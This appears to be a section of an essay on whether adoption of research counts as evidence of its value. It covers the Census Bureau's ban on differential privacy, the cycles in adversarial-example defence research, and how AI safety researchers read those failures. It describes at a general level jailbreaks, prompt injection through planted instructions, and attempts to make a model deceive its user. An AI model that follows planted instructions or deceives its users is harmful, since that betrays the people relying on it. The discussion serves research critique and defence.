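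The Department argued that noise had undermined confidence in its figures. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data from the Census Bureau* (2026) reports that the Department did not respond when NPR asked for examples of the "indiscriminate" use it complained of. Still, the complaint about accuracy has some basis. Protecting a single count with an ε of 1 typically changes it by between one and two people. That is negligible for a city but about 5% of an average census block, which had 29 residents in 2010. Many data users had feared that the 2020 figures would be useless for drawing electoral districts, and Alabama sued to stop the new system. The state eventually dropped the case, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy data.

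Nobody had found an error in the mathematics. The guarantee was as good in July 2026 as in May, but official uptake had gone from the most prominent deployment in the country to a prohibition. The order also bans swapping, the method that had failed its test, so the ban doesn't separate good protection from bad. One of the two remaining options is withholding data, which the Bureau had moved away from in 1990. If users of census data had rejected the noise because it ruined their work, that would be evidence against the method's usefulness. A decision by the parent department, which critics consider political, is much weaker evidence.

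### How a scored problem keeps producing papers

Clear, quantifiable rules may help explain why researchers kept producing defences that few outsiders seemed to want. Gilmer and colleagues took the number of papers using lp norms as a sign of how much such rules encourage further work. A researcher with a public dataset, an epsilon and a few graphics processors can produce a result, and a reviewer can compare it with the previous best. Neither needs a firm's data or permission. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* adds that the papers are fun to read because they show tiny changes making clever machines look silly.

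In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini distinguishes research that identifies new problems from research that solves known ones. He plots the field's papers between the two, and they cluster together. He would like more people to study real systems, because doing so exposes limitations that don't appear in the standard setting. For example, someone attacking a content filter may not know how the service processes an image before classifying it. Carlini assesses papers on whether they have new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model, and the work on ad blocking meets all three criteria. When discussing defences, he writes that he cares "that we learn something new."

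Researchers can keep publishing on a known problem for a long time even if no product changes. A defence paper reports a higher score, an attack paper shows that the score was wrong, and another defence follows. Gilmer and colleagues call these "cycles of falsification" and blame a measure that nobody can compute exactly, so a defence can look good because the attack used to test it was weak.

The cycle doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose 20 groups each try an idea that does nothing, and each has a 10% chance of running its attack badly enough to see a large improvement. There is an 88% chance that at least one group will have an impressive result to submit. The ideas that showed no improvement go unreported, so reviewers see only those that seemed to work.

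Reviewers have missed some glaring errors in how researchers tested their defences. In his 2024 talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence from that year's IEEE Security and Privacy, one of the leading security conferences. The model classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly. When he ran the attack supplied with the defence, accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%, a result the paper's authors had tried to explain. An attack that raises accuracy is probably changing the images in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

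Carlini had complained of the same pattern in 2020. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving*, he wrote that new defences still relied on obfuscated gradients, the flaw behind the failures of 2018. The researchers who proposed them knew about the flaw and argued at length that they had avoided it, but they were wrong in every case. Carlini said he still believed in the research direction but was concerned by the rate at which top conferences accepted broken defences.

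Outside users would have helped by acting as extra reviewers. Users soon complain if a spam filter stops no spam, but a defence against an attacker who doesn't exist can fail for years without affecting anyone.

Defining a problem precisely makes bad defences easier to expose, so precision itself is not to blame. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence against adversarial images works. Cipher designers also work on precisely defined problems. The trouble starts when researchers keep improving a score that no longer indicates anything else they care about.

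### What AI safety researchers have drawn from the case

Carlini gave his talk to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He offered his own field as a warning, since its researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He argued that alignment researchers face a harder problem and perhaps have less time. He advised them to avoid any goal that requires first solving adversarial examples.

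He also explained why considering an attacker is useful even for people who worry about accidents. If someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its user can't do so, the model is very unlikely to deceive its user by chance. The reverse does not follow, because a model that fails against a determined attacker may still behave well in ordinary use.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues developed the warning in a paper first posted in February 2025 and published in 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Attacks on image classifiers had a clear goal, a limit on the attacker and a simple score. The researchers argue that problems involving large language models (LLMs) are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they discuss six of them.

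Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse, illustrate all three difficulties:

- *Definition.* "Harmful" has no formal meaning, and no natural limit applies to the attacker, because the model should never produce the forbidden content whatever the prompt.
- *Solution.* Text comes in separate words, so an attacker can't nudge it along a gradient as easily as a pixel value. People still found better attacks by hand than programs did, which leaves defenders without an automatic way to search for the worst case.
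- *Evaluation.* Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can then score almost perfectly, because it fails on the same cases as the judge.

Other areas have lost their original definitions. Machine unlearning first meant making a model indistinguishable from one trained without a particular record, and exact methods for this exist. With language models, people want to remove everything a model has learned about a topic such as biological weapons, but that topic overlaps with ordinary biology. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat an experiment on the same system.

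In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to drop artificial limits and study attackers who might exist. Researchers working on language models did so, but they gave up the limits that had let them measure progress. Rando and colleagues consider the reply that this change is healthy because the field is finally working on real security instead of a toy problem. They also consider the view that models are already becoming harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of average cases, but see barely any improvement in the worst case and doubt that current methods could measure it reliably.

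They propose that each paper state whether it is about security or science. A security paper can demonstrate a clear and immediate danger even if nobody can define the harm exactly, while a science paper should choose a narrow, formal problem, like the one the lp norm once provided. This would answer much of the criticism of the vision papers, which often claimed to matter for security but followed the rules of a scientific exercise.

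Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make a similar recommendation in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They blame a decade of slow progress on researchers who pursued target scores without rigorous, standardised evaluation, and fear the same will happen with language models. Both are position papers that argue from selected examples, and neither measures how much progress a field with better objectives would have made.

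Another response is to plan for failure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will remain vulnerable to adversarial attack. It favours alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components over further work on robustness, partly because extensive robustness research had made only modest progress. Firms that back up a weak classifier with account checks and human review have made a similar choice.

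These arguments rest on benchmark scores, broken defences and the difficulty of measuring success, which are more direct evidence than what firms chose to install. The uptake argument would be even harder to apply to alignment, because some of that research concerns systems that don't exist yet. Nobody can deploy a safeguard for a future system today, so we can learn almost nothing about its quality from its lack of users. Gilmer and colleagues also wanted researchers to consider hypothetical future threats, but with a bias towards real-world situations.

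The exemption leaves research on future systems without the correction that users provide, and researchers can always say that the need will come later. It also doesn't cover all alignment work. Jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, affect products that people use now. The developers of those products can try a proposed defence today, and two of the four researchers behind *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* work at one of them, Anthropic. When such a developer tests a safeguard and rejects it, the decision is evidence of how useful the safeguard is.

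### Questions that make uptake informative

Whether a decision not to use a piece of research counts against it depends on who was meant to use the result, whether they could have, and what they used instead.

| Result and intended user | Could they use it? | What did they use instead? | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, for genetic totals at the National Institutes of Health in 2008 | Not yet, since the detailed methods came later | Restricted access | Little about the method |
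| Differential privacy, at the Census Bureau after June 2026 | Yes, until the Department banned it | Coarser or missing figures | More about the Department's priorities than about the method |
| Robust image models, at a firm that expects no attacks | Often, at some cost in accuracy | Nothing, or ordinary access controls | Little about the method, more about demand |
| Robust image models, at a service that fights spam daily | Yes, with skilled staff | Checks on accounts and behaviour | The defence may address the wrong part of the problem |
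| Adversarial training, for Gmail's file-type classifier | Yes, and engineers had test results | Scrambling with a secret key | The method cost too much accuracy for this task |

The last row is the most informative. The people choosing a defence faced a working attack, understood the research and could compare adversarial training with its rivals on their own data. Their trial is stronger evidence against adversarial training than its absence at a hundred firms that never considered it, though the trial involved files rather than photographs. For vision, the most useful evidence would be similar tests by operators of face checks, plate readers and content filters, published with the attack they feared, the defences they tried and why they chose something else.
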